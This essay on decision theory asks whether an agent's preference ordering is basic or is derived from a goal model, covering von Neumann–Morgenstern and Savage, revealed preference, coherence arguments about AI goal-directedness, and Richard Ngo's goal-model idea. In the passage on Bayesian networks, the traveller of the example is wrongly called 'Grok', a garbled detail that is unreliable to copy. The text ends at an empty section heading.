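# Goal models and utility functions: does a preference ordering come from something deeper?

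## Preference orderings, utility functions and goal models

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, among their options. It usually describes what an agent wants as a preference ordering, a ranking that specifies, for pairs of outcomes, which one the agent prefers or whether it is indifferent between them. A utility function assigns numbers to the ranked outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones. A goal model is an internal structure that represents what the agent wants and how the parts fit together, and the agent can work out rankings from it. A preference ordering and a goal model may both correctly describe the same agent. The dispute is over whether the ranking is basic and "goals" are a loose way of talking about it, or whether the agent computes rankings, as it needs them, from a richer source.

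Economists have changed their minds about a similar question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they once started from quantities of pleasure, and preferring X to Y meant getting more pleasure from X. In 1909, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure those quantities and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Economists then treated the ranking as fundamental, and later theorists defined utility to fit it.

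### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

The formal theory needs only one relation, "at least as good as", written A ≽ B. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent between them (A ~ B) when both hold. An ordering is complete if every pair of options satisfies A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both, and transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C.

Real people can easily violate transitivity. Suppose a drinker is offered 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The best-known argument for requiring transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents each time she swaps a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer can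 take her through the full cycle twice, leaving her with the stamp she started with and 60 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will always pay for the next swap, however much she has already paid.

Any complete and transitive ordering of a finite set of outcomes can be represented by a utility function. One such function assigns each outcome the number of outcomes that it is at least as good as, so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For three outcomes with no ties, this gives 3, 2 and 1, but 900, 17 and −4 would work equally well, because only the order of the numbers matters.

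When the set of options is infinite, a complete and transitive preference ordering may have no utility function that represents it. Suppose two goods vary continuously, and someone gives the first absolute priority, so that the second only breaks ties. Her ordering is complete and transitive, but Gérard Debreu proved that no standard utility function represents it, a result recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*. For each amount of the first good, a utility function would have to give a bundle with more of the second good a higher number than a bundle with less, and the gap between those numbers is an interval on the number line. Intervals for different amounts of the first good cannot overlap, and the line has room for only countably many such intervals, but the possible amounts are uncountable.

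Risk brings in more information. A lottery L yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, and its expected utility is the probability-weighted average:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak traces the idea of utility to Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer, who noticed that extra money brings less satisfaction the more a person already has. That would explain why a person may sensibly take a sure $100 over an even chance of $50 or $150, although the average payout is the same.

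Once the ranking includes lotteries, the utility numbers can no longer vary so freely. If the best, middle and worst of three outcomes have utilities 10, 6 and 0, an even chance of the best or worst has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers getting the middle outcome for certain. Squaring the utilities gives 100, 36 and 0, which keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the gamble's expected utility is now 50, so an agent with these utilities would prefer the gamble. Doubling the original utilities and adding 7 gives 27, 19 and 7. The gamble's expected utility is then 17, so the agent still prefers the middle outcome. In general, replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, preserves the ranking of lotteries, because the probabilities sum to one and every expected utility EU therefore becomes a·EU + b.

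Scale and zero point are also the only features of a utility function that can be chosen freely. Once the best and worst outcomes have numbers, the middle outcome's number follows from the probability of "best" at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome. In the example that probability is 0.6. Representation theorems use the same method to construct utilities from choices. Temperature scales are similar, since zero is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both scales. Buchak therefore does not count the zero point among the "real" facts about an agent. "The" utility function of an agent is shorthand for a class of functions that all represent the same ordering over lotteries.

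### Goal models

In *On Goal-Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) describes a goal-model as an agent's internal representation of how it wants the world to be. He considers it the same type of thing as a world-model, which represents how the world is. He calls the idea inchoate because, he says, he does not know what a world-model is.

The word "goal" can mislead here, because a goal model is supposed to contain more information than a preference ranking, but "goal" can also mean something that contains less. In *Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, a goal is a proposition for the agent to make true or keep true, such as that a robot delivers a coffee and a banana to Sam without making a mess on the way. A proposition only separates outcomes where it holds from outcomes where it fails, whereas Sam's preferences rank cappuccino above black coffee and black coffee above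 tea.

A reader's reply to *On Goal-Models* draws a comparison with the difference between extension and intension. The extension of an expression or a program is its input-output mapping, and the intension is how that mapping is specified. In the logician Gottlob Frege's standard example, "morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but one describes it as a bright thing seen in the morning and the other as one seen in the evening. In programming, a function's source code gives its intension, and its extension is the lookup table one would get by running the code on every valid input.

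Two programs can each take a whole number n and return the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, one by adding the numbers in a loop and the other by computing n(n + 1)/2. Their lookup tables are identical, so nobody could tell from the table which program produced it. The difference still matters to anyone who has to use or alter the programs. At n = 1,000,000, the loop performs about a million additions, while the formula needs one addition, one multiplication and one halving. If the user wants the sum of the squares instead, a small edit fixes the loop, but the formula must be replaced.

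In the comparison, the ordering is the table and the goal model is the program. According to the reply, an agent can sometimes derive an ordering, or a class of utility functions, from its goal model. A bounded agent, one with limited time, memory and computation, may be able to do this only approximately or only for the region in which it has to act. The full ordering can be very large. Twenty yes-or-no features give just over a million possible outcomes, which form about 550 billion pairs. An agent is unlikely to store a preference for every pair when a few lines of code could compute any of them as needed.

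Still, a utility function can also be a program. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a plan at the research group QURI to encode utility functions in software and use them directly for decisions. Such a function has source code, so it has an intension as well as an extension. The distinction is therefore between a mapping and whatever computes it, not between numbers and goal models. A defender of utility functions could accept this distinction and still argue that a scoring program is the only goal model an agent needs.

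### Three houses and a fourth

Two buyers look at three houses, A, B and C. One wants quiet and does not care about gardens, while the other wants a garden and does not care about noise.

| House | Traffic noise | Garden | Her ranking | His ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 dB | 300 m² | 1st | 1st |
| B | 50 dB | 100 m² | 2nd | 2nd |
| C | 65 dB | none | 3rd | 3rd |

An estate agent who knows only the rankings cannot tell the buyers apart, because any ordinal utility function that fits one buyer's ranking of the three houses also fits the other's. Then house D comes on the market, at 30 dB and with no garden. The woman ranks it first, while the man ranks it last, tied with C. Their reasons had always differed, but their rankings showed this only once a house had one attribute without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives a similar example,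 in which someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

The buyers ranked three houses the same way, but their full preference orderings differed. Even before D was built, a utility function over all possible houses would have given it a high number for her and a low one for him. Decision theorists allow for this. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, took an outcome, as Buchak puts it, "to be specified so as to include everything an agent cares about". If outcomes are described that fully, the house example is not an argument against utility functions.

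The answer requires somebody to know what the agent cares about before writing the list of outcomes. The table includes noise and garden size but not the colour of the front door, because the story began with the buyers' reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would have taken it if there had been an orange as well. As choices between "apple" and "nothing", these look inconsistent, since the presence of an orange she does not want changes her choice. The inconsistency disappears if one option is redescribed as "taking the last piece of fruit", but whoever redescribes it that way has already understood that Erna is being polite.

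The example leaves two questions to answer separately. The first is what an observer misses if they know the preference ordering for only some outcomes. The second is what they would still miss if they knew it for all outcomes.

Clean cases for the question about complete knowledge are surprisingly hard to find. Suppose that the first buyer wants quiet because she believes it will help her sleep, while her sister wants quiet for its own sake. They rank every possible house alike, including D. A doctor then persuades both that noise has no effect on sleep, and only the buyer changes her ranking. A defender of orderings can reply, as before, that this doesn't show identical orderings hiding different goals, because the sisters' preferences differed from the start if the outcomes include hours of sleep and the probabilities include the belief about noise. This reply works less well for the two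 summing programs, which agree on every possible input but differ in the computing resources they use and in how easily someone can adapt them to a new task.

### Two ways for an ordering to be partial

An ordering can leave out a pair of outcomes because the agent has not yet compared them, even though its goals and knowledge imply an answer that more thought would produce. Alternatively, the goals themselves may not rank the pair, in which case further computation from those goals will not produce a ranking. The reply under Ngo's post uses "partial" to mean part of a full order, which need not contain any incomparable pairs, whereas a partial order in mathematics can contain them.

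A third buyer wants both quiet and a garden, but has no rate at which she would exchange one for the other. She ranks A above B and B above C, because each is better than the next on both counts. She also ranks D above C, since D is quieter and neither has a garden. She can't rank A against D, because D is quieter but A has 300 m² of lawn. She is not indifferent between them. If she were, a slightly better version of A, at 34 dB, would beat D by transitivity, but she is just as undecided between D and the improved A.

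No single utility function can represent her ordering exactly, because it must give A and D either equal or unequal numbers, and she neither is indifferent between them nor prefers one. A function can still match the rankings she does have, by giving A a higher number than B whenever A ≻ B. Many functions do that, some with D above A and others with A above D. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under fairly wide conditions, the whole set of such functions is enough to recover the incomplete ordering.

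The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the territory a little more finely. Some gaps can close in exactly one way, typically because the agent has lacked knowledge or time to reflect; these are the comparisons not yet done. Others could close in several ways, as when the third buyer settles on an exchange rate that her present goals do not dictate. Still others may never close. The encyclopedia's examples include a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. (Its entry also uses "partial preferences" for rankings by one aspect, such as the sustainability of a building design. Those can be perfectly complete, and have nothing to do with gaps.)

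A bounded agent can save effort by leaving some gaps in its preference ordering. Someone who prefers one of five objects to each of the others can choose after four comparisons, while a complete ranking would cover ten pairs. In *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, Sven Ove Hansson derives the rules of preference from the requirements that preferences should guide choice and that agents should avoid spending too much effort on comparisons. He finds that a single decision requires much less than completeness and transitivity.

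### What "preferences are basic" can mean

People who call preferences basic may be making a claim about evidence. Few of us can find our own utilities by introspection, but we can say which of two things we would take. Frank Ramsey used such choices in 1926 to measure beliefs. If someone would rather have a prize depend on heads than on tails, they must think heads more likely. Someone who thinks preferences come from goal models can accept nearly all of this, since choices are evidence about goal models too. But it is doubtful that choices are the only evidence, because people also have preferences about things nobody can choose, such as which lottery ticket wins, and we can learn those preferences by asking.

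A bolder claim is that the agent's mind contains a ranking and nothing beneath it from which the ranking comes. Some economists who seem to hold this view are declining to discuss the mind at all. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, for instance, wrote in 2008 that standard economics does not address mental processes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues against reducing preferences to choices. A preference between two sweets may be simple, but a student has to construct a preference between university courses from what she expects each to lead to and how she values those results. This is similar to a goal model producing rankings. In their psychological work, Payne, Bettman and Johnson hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked, influenced by how the question is framed. This suggests that there is neither a stored ordering nor a stable structure behind it.

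A utility function that fits an agent's behaviour is little evidence that the agent's preferences come from something deeper. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* constructs such a function for any agent. The function assigns an action after a given history a utility of 1 if the agent would take it and 0 otherwise, so the agent maximises expected utility whatever it does. *Realism and representations in decision theory* points out that even where preferences determine a unique set of probabilities, those probabilities are unique only relative to a chosen rule for combining probabilities with utilities. Multiplying every probability by ten and adjusting the rule to match gives the same preferences.

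The remaining claim is that being rational means having coherent preferences, wherever they came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the standard theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Buchak separates two norms, both called "maximise expected utility". Under the first, an agent should maximise the expectation of the utility function it has. Under the second, its preferences need only maximise the expectation of some utility function, and only this norm is equivalent to obeying axioms on preferences. She compares the axioms to logic, which tests whether beliefs are consistent without regard to their content. A decision theorist can grant that preferences come from a goal model and still insist on the axioms, just as a logician need not suppose that people derive their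 beliefs from the laws of logic. The two views would conflict if a sound goal model could leave pairs of outcomes unranked, because standard expected utility theory requires a complete ordering.

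## Taking the ordering as basic: representation theorems

An advantage of starting from preferences is that agents can report them and others can check them. If a few conditions on preferences are enough to determine the utilities, and perhaps the probabilities too, decision theory gets all its numbers without explaining what goes on in the agent's head. The best-known result of this kind comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

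### From four axioms to a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries whose probabilities the agent knows. Their theorem needs four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The other two concern probabilities, and textbooks state them in slightly different ways:

- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is some probability p at which B is exactly as good as a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
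- Independence: for any lottery C and any p above zero, A ≽ B holds exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing both options with the same third thing, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

The house buyer who cares only about quiet ranks house D first and house C last, so we give D the number 1 and C the number 0. For houses A and B, we ask her what chance of getting D, with C as the alternative, would be exactly as good as getting that house for certain. Continuity guarantees that there is such a chance. If she says 90% for A and 70% for B, then A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.7.

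Suppose she can enter one of two ballots, which she has never compared. The first gives her A or C with equal chances, and the second gives her B with a 60% chance and C otherwise. By independence, she can replace A and B with the gambles she found equally good. The first ballot is then as good as a 45% chance of D (0.5 × 0.9) and the second as good as a 42% chance of D (0.6 × 0.7), with C otherwise. Independence also implies that a larger chance of the best house instead of the worst is better, so she must prefer the first ballot. These chances, 0.45 and 0.42, are also the ballots' expected utilities. Every lottery over the four houses reduces in the same way, so ranking lotteries by expected utility always agrees with her preferences.

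Two answers about single houses have settled infinitely many comparisons between lotteries, which spares a bounded agent a lot of work, but only on questions of risk. If houses differed in twenty yes-or-no features, she would need to give roughly a million answers, because independence relates mixtures of outcomes to one another but doesn't relate one house's features to another's. The numbers also combine attitudes that a psychologist might want to separate. The number would be 0.7 whether she said 70% because 50 decibels hardly bothers her or because she dislikes gambling with her home.

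### Deriving the probabilities as well

Most real choices do not come with known probabilities. Leonard Savage's theorem starts from acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each way the world might be. Suppose one card will be drawn from a pack numbered 1 to 100, and someone is indifferent about which card wins her a prize. If she finds "the prize if it rains tomorrow" exactly as good as "the prize if the card is between 1 and 37", her probability of rain is 0.37. Once he had probabilities, Savage could construct utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. His main axiom, the sure-thing principle, corresponds to their independence axiom. If two acts have the same results whenever it stays dry, her preference between them depends only on their results when it rains.

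Savage's axioms fix a single probability function, and a utility function up to its scale and zero point. (Richard Jeffrey's later theory, which ranks propositions, does not guarantee unique probabilities.) Savage's uniqueness result depends on assuming that a prize is equally good whatever the state of the world. Suppose a homeowner thinks a fire is 1% likely and would find any sum of money three times as valuable after one. She ranks every bet on the fire exactly as someone would who thinks a fire is about 2.9% likely and values money the same in both cases. Her preferences settle only the product of probability and value, and the theorist assigns her the 2.9% probability and the constant value of money by convention. For this reason, the philosophers Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, doubt that the standard theorems correctly describe people like us.

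### "As if" and revealed preference

*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes an orthodox reading on which probabilities and utilities are mathematical constructs out of a person's preferences. For the buyer to have them is just for her preferences to match the resulting expected utility calculation. On this reading, the first ballot has the higher expected utility because she prefers it, rather than the other way round. She chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and there is no further question about whether she really is.

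Many economists treat preference in a similar way. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes their view roughly as the claim that preferring a to b is just choosing a over b, or being someone who would. This is revealed preference theory, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. Its own representation theorems show when a pattern of choices fits some preference relation. A typical condition is that if someone picks an item from a menu, she also picks it from any shortened version of that menu that still includes it. Erna, the dinner guest who takes an apple when there is also an orange but declines the apple when it is the last piece of fruit, violates this condition.

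Gul and Pesendorfer wrote the best-known recent manifesto for this view, *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), to oppose psychologists and neuroscientists who hoped to reform economic theory. A critical review by Econlib (2006) finds a sensible core in the essay, which is that findings in one field cannot contradict another field if the two are about different things. A brain scan cannot refute an economic model that predicts only purchases, because the model does not describe brains. From there, it is easy to go further and treat mental structure as irrelevant if it changes no choice. If two theories of a buyer's mind predict the same purchases at every price, an economist who forecasts demand does not need to distinguish between them.

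The review objects that Gul and Pesendorfer almost make the separation true by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* disputes their description of economics itself. It argues that the standard theory has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, so economists already use other evidence. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) compares preferences to electrons, arguing that both are real and that scientists infer both from what they can observe. It also rejects the neuroeconomic approach of explaining behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states.

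Another common criticism is that choices reveal nothing about preferences until the observer knows what the agent believes. Someone who takes a cup of tea believing it is coffee has not shown a preference for tea. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts this but argues that economists can still treat preferences as choices between options, provided they describe those options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs.

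Thoma argues that there are positive reasons to leave the causes of choice unspecified. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation and after long deliberation. Researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. A theory of consistent choice applies to all these cases, even where the agent doesn't plausibly have the mental states that a theory of mental preferences requires.

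Thoma also argues from how detailed the objects of preference must be. When we explain why someone drank from a mug, we mention a wish to drink some coffee. Decision theory needs a more detailed description, because the same person may leave the coffee alone when running late or when a flatmate would go without. The preference must be for something like coffee in the morning, on a day when the person is not running late, with enough left for the flatmate. Thoma finds it implausible that people have mental attitudes to such detailed objects. She therefore recommends treating the detailed preferences as a record of choices and inferring from their pattern the coarser attitudes that explain those choices.

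This defence makes the ordering basic only as a description. Thoma calls the attitudes that explain choices more fundamental than the preferences, so her black box is not empty. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, opposes even this limited revival of revealed preference theory. The argument from idleness also works only for an observer who already has the whole ordering. An economist who knew only how the two buyers ranked houses A, B and C would need the structure to predict their bids for D.

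### One set of preferences, several minds

Even if somebody's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, her beliefs need not be probabilities, because another scale of belief with a matching decision rule can yield the same preferences. Lyle Zynda's example, from 2000, replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that belief runs from 1 to 10. These numbers break the rules of probability, because heads and tails each score 5.5, which adds up to 11, while a certainty scores only 10. The matching decision rule multiplies each possible outcome's utility by b, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results. An even chance of utilities 10 and 0 comes to (55 − 10) + (0 − 0) = 45, and a certain utility of 6 comes to 60 − 6 = 54. The rule always gives nine times the expected utility, which is 5 and 6 in these two cases, so an agent who follows it has exactly the preferences of an expected utility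 maximiser.

The usual answer is that b is probability in a different notation. *Realism and representations in decision theory* develops this answer by examining when two such representations are different psychological theories and when they are the same theory written differently. The answer seems right in this example, since subtracting 1 from b and dividing by 9 gives p. Zynda concluded that a realist about degrees of belief needs further considerations, such as simplicity, to single out the probabilistic version as the true one.

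Meacham and Weisberg describe a case in which no conversion of the theorem's output can recover an agent's actual beliefs and desires. Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility. If his beliefs and desires were replaced with those of his enemy Moriarty but his preferences stayed the same, he would no longer maximise expected utility given his new beliefs and desires. Yet the theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, because preferences are its only input. They write that one could similarly represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic.

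Meacham and Weisberg would say that the theorem does not rule out this Holmes. To call him impossible, one must also assume that a person's preferences can't be so independent of what he believes and wants, which is a claim about how minds work. If that assumption is empirical, they think the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not to save $10 on a computer costing over $2,000. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000), and the second requires the reverse. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning cut to a quarter, so the pattern violates independence.

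A theorist can defend the axioms by counting more things towards utility. Perhaps the grocery shopper enjoys a bargain that is large relative to the price. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if every impulse and bias counts towards utility, then utility is merely "the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and it is trivial that people maximise it. Utility would also no longer match what we mean by "wanted" when we say that somebody gave in to temptation and acted against what she wanted.

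The theorems might still support norms of rationality. The familiar argument is that rational people satisfy the axioms, that anyone who satisfies them can be represented as an expected utility maximiser with probabilistic beliefs, and that rational people therefore have such beliefs and maximise expected utility. Holmes is a counterexample to the last step, because his preferences satisfy every axiom while his actual beliefs and values recommend something else. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that the normative argument covertly relies on the psychological claim they have rejected. A supporter could retreat to a norm that Buchak distinguishes, which requires only that preferences maximise the expectation of some utility function. But this is an odd standard of rationality, because Holmes meets it even though his preferences conflict with his own beliefs and values.

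Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have rarely distinguished the problem of measuring belief and desire from the problem of justifying claims about how beliefs and desires ought to behave. Most of these objections do not undermine the use of the theorems for measurement. The buyer's 70% is good evidence about how much she minds 50 decibels, provided that she has such an attitude and that it shapes her answer. But a theorist who uses the theorems this way assumes that there are attitudes to measure, and so no longer treats the ordering as basic.

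### Starting from probability and utility

Easwaran reverses the order of construction by taking probabilities and utilities as given and asking which preferences an agent ought to have in light of them. He starts with an uncontroversial preference relation and extends it with judgements of indifference, on the principle that if one ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then one ought to prefer A to C.

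A fair coin can illustrate this. Act A yields a utility of 10 on heads and 5 on tails, while act C yields 4 on heads and 9 on tails. Neither act is better on both outcomes. But since heads and tails are equally likely, it is reasonable to be indifferent between C and an act B that swaps C's payoffs, yielding 9 on heads and 4 on tails. A is better than B on both outcomes, so one ought to prefer A to C. This argument doesn't require computing averages, though comparing them (7.5 for A and 6.5 for C) gives the same result.

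With enough such steps, Easwaran recovers all the preferences of classical expected utility theory and some others. He checks at each stage that no later judgement reverses an earlier one, so he can prove consistency, which Savage had to assume. He can also handle acts of infinite value, which standard theorems exclude. In one of his examples, a person entering heaven can choose how good each of infinitely many days will be, with each day's happiness measured as a whole number. One sequence of days is plausibly better than another if it is higher on all but finitely many days, but no assignment of real numbers to the sequences reproduces this ordering.

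Easwaran's approach gives up completeness, leaving some pairs of acts unranked. Someone may compare a life in the army with a life in the priesthood and reach no overall verdict. Other gaps may just mean that the theory is unfinished, and he takes no stand on which are which. Anyone who believes that rationality requires a complete ordering will count this against him, but von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness as their first axiom, which doesn't show that agents have it. A harder problem is that utilities no longer come from preferences, so Easwaran's theory needs an outside account of where they do come from.

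### When every policy maximises something

The axioms constrain behaviour only if something limits what counts as an outcome. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* removes all limits by treating whole histories of the world as outcomes. It assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent would do at each step and 0 to anything else. A robot that only twitches then scores 100 over a hundred steps, and any other policy scores less. An agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A" does equally well by its own function. The stamp collector who went round the dealer's cycle twice and lost 60 cents is also a perfect maximiser under this construction, because losing 60 cents in exactly that way counts as her most preferred history.

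Shah's construction assumes a deterministic world in which each policy leads to one history. Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries, and this world has none. Transitivity still applies, but anyone can satisfy it by ranking the chosen history above the rest. Shah still considers the theorem useful to an agent that already has probabilistic beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes, because the agent can use it to work out how to act. He objects to inferring that a system has goals from the fact that it is intelligent. He grants that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that somebody can write down is likely to be fairly simple. Restricting outcomes to snapshots of the world at a moment would make the axioms more restrictive, but utility functions over snapshots ignore how a situation came about,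 which people often care about.

Katja Grace's reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (March 2021), argues that agents are under pressure to become more consistent over time. If the stamp collector also wants to keep her money, she has a reason to revise one of her three preferences once she notices the loss. A company that sells trading software has a reason to discard any version that trades in circles. This seems right, and it restores content to the theorem, but a twitching robot that wants nothing has no reason to change. The collector and the company are under pressure only because they already care about money, which is a much narrower thing than a ranking of complete histories.

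Other participants in the debate appealed to simplicity. A utility function that lists every action in every history is as long as the policy it copies and predicts nothing more. "She wants water, and she believes there is a fountain in the square" is short, and it predicts what a traveller will do in a city she has never visited. On this view, the substantive claim is that a simple utility function and simple beliefs explain a capable agent's behaviour. This claim could be tested, but it does not follow from the coherence axioms, and some agents fit it badly. For example, an agent might follow the rule "never lie", which is very short but awkward to express as a score for states of the world.

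Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. A preference for quiet is simple to state in a language that has a word for noise, but complicated in one that can only list the positions of air molecules. Anyone who allows only simple utility functions has to choose the terms in which to write them, because the ordering doesn't determine those terms.

### Getting structure out of an ordering

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define a goal as a preference relation and try to derive the agent's categories from it. In reinforcement learning, where an AI agent learns from rewards by trial and error, a designer normally supplies a description of the possible states and, separately, a reward for reaching them. For chess, the states might be the positions of the pieces, and the reward 1, −1 or 0 for a win, loss or draw. Amir and colleagues argue that a living agent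 has no correct list of states to start from. A pedestrian trying to cross a road should attend to the crossing and its signal, but if she wants a taxi, she should attend to which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group particular things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. For example, various objects are cups to a thirsty person because she can drink from all of them.

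The formal version defines an experience as a sequence of actions and observations. The agent has a fixed model of its environment, so each policy it might follow determines a probability distribution over experiences. A goal ranks these distributions, so that for any two, the agent either prefers one or regards them as equivalent. Amir and colleagues use the term "telic state", from the Greek *telos* (end or purpose), for the set of all distributions equivalent to a given one.

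Suppose that a rat can follow three policies in a maze, which lead to food with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 and to water with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. When the rat is hungry, the first two policies belong to one telic state and the third to another. When it is thirsty, the first policy belongs to one telic state and the other two to another. The rat's categories change with its ranking. Similarly, someone walking to the park can treat all routes as equivalent until she wants coffee on the way. Then she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. On this account, learning means changing one's policy so that the experiences it produces diverge less from the desired kind.

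The derivation resolves part of the complaint about vocabulary, because the distinctions that matter to the agent follow from the ranking and nobody has to supply them in advance. But the ranking covers all of the infinitely many possible distributions over experiences, so no rat could store it. Amir and colleagues suggest that a goal orders distributions by how likely they are to yield desirable outcomes, such as reaching food. A rat with that goal needs only a representation of food, a model of the maze and a way to estimate the probability of reaching food. It can then compute any part of the ranking when it has to choose.

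## Richard Ngo's proposal: a goal as a model of the wanted world

Unlike Amir and colleagues, who start from a ranking, Richard Ngo starts from a representation of what the agent wants. In *On Goal-Models*, posted on 2 February 2026, he proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a world-model. This proposal is only as clear as the idea of a world-model, and he spends part of the post looking for a better account of what a world-model is.

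### Distance from a goal

Ngo's proposal is inspired by predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts when it is wrong. On this theory, beliefs and goals are both generative models, which can produce examples of what they describe. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, while goals mainly "predict" what it will do. Ngo adds in the comments that both kinds of model predict observations and actions, and differ mostly in emphasis.

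If beliefs and goals have the same form, an agent can compare them and ask how far the world is from what it wants. Ngo goes too far when he says that distance from a goal, or movement towards it, makes no sense in terms of utility functions. If a bare building site has a utility of 0 and a finished cathedral has a utility of 1, a half-built cathedral has a utility somewhere in between, and changing the scale or the zero point doesn't alter what fraction of the way it has come. But this fraction measures value, which can differ a lot from progress. A cathedral that lacks only its roof may be nearly finished and still be almost useless to people who want to hold services in it. By comparing the building with a model of the finished cathedral, an agent can also see that the roof is missing, and so what to build next.

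### Parts that disagree

Ngo is dissatisfied with defining a world-model as anything that generates predictions. He compares this to defining a parliament as a thing that generates laws, which is accurate but leaves out the disagreement and bargaining that produce them. He suspects that a world-model consists of many smaller models, each covering part of the world, and that the main question is how these become consistent enough to produce one prediction.

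One formal model of such disagreement is the probabilistic dependency graph, which Richardson and Halpern (2020), in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, introduced for beliefs. In their example, a traveller is 95% sure that guns are illegal in the district she is visiting. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that the law prohibits "floomps". She then learns that "floomp" is probably another word for gun, and becomes 92% sure that the two have the same legal status. Her beliefs about floomps now imply that guns are illegal with a probability of only 16.4% (0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08), which conflicts with her original 95%.

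A Bayesian network, a standard diagram of how variables depend on one another, always represents a single consistent probability distribution, so Grok would have to give up or change a belief before she could record the new one. In a probabilistic dependency graph, each arrow carries its own probabilities, and arrows may conflict. She can add the new arrow, notice the conflict, look up the law, and delete the arrow if it turns out to be wrong. Had she merged everything at once, she would have lost the original probabilities she needs to trace the mistake.

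To get a single answer from a graph, Richardson and Halpern score each candidate distribution μ by how far it diverges from the probabilities p on each arrow. They use relative entropy:

D(μ‖p) = Σ μ(x) ln(μ(x)/p(x))

The divergence is zero when μ and p agree and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A candidate's total is the sum of the arrows' divergences, each weighted by how much the modeller trusts that arrow. The candidate with the lowest total is the best compromise, and its total is the inconsistency of the graph.

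Suppose two equally trusted forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.2 and 0.8. Some candidate answers score as follows, in nats:

| Candidate chance of rain | Divergence from 0.2 | Divergence from 0.8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| 0.4 | 0.105 | 0.382 | 0.487 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.446 |
| 0.8 | 0.832 | 0 | 0.832 |

The best answer is 0.5. *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (Richardson, 2022) gives a formula for the inconsistency of any two sources p and q. When each has a confidence of 1, the inconsistency is −2 ln Σ√(p(x)q(x)), which here is −2 ln 0.8, or about 0.446 nats. Raising the first forecaster's confidence to 3 moves the best answer to one third.

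Forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55 also give a compromise of 0.5, but with an inconsistency of only 0.010 nats. Someone who hears only "50%" can't tell whether the forecasters nearly agreed or whether one of them must have made a serious mistake. Richardson and Halpern stress that the single distribution leaves out important information in the graph. A compromise can be even less helpful with goals. If one part of an architect's goal model gives a tower a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8, the best compromise is 0.5, which amounts to tossing a coin. She would do better to find out why the two parts disagree.

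### Resolving conflicts locally

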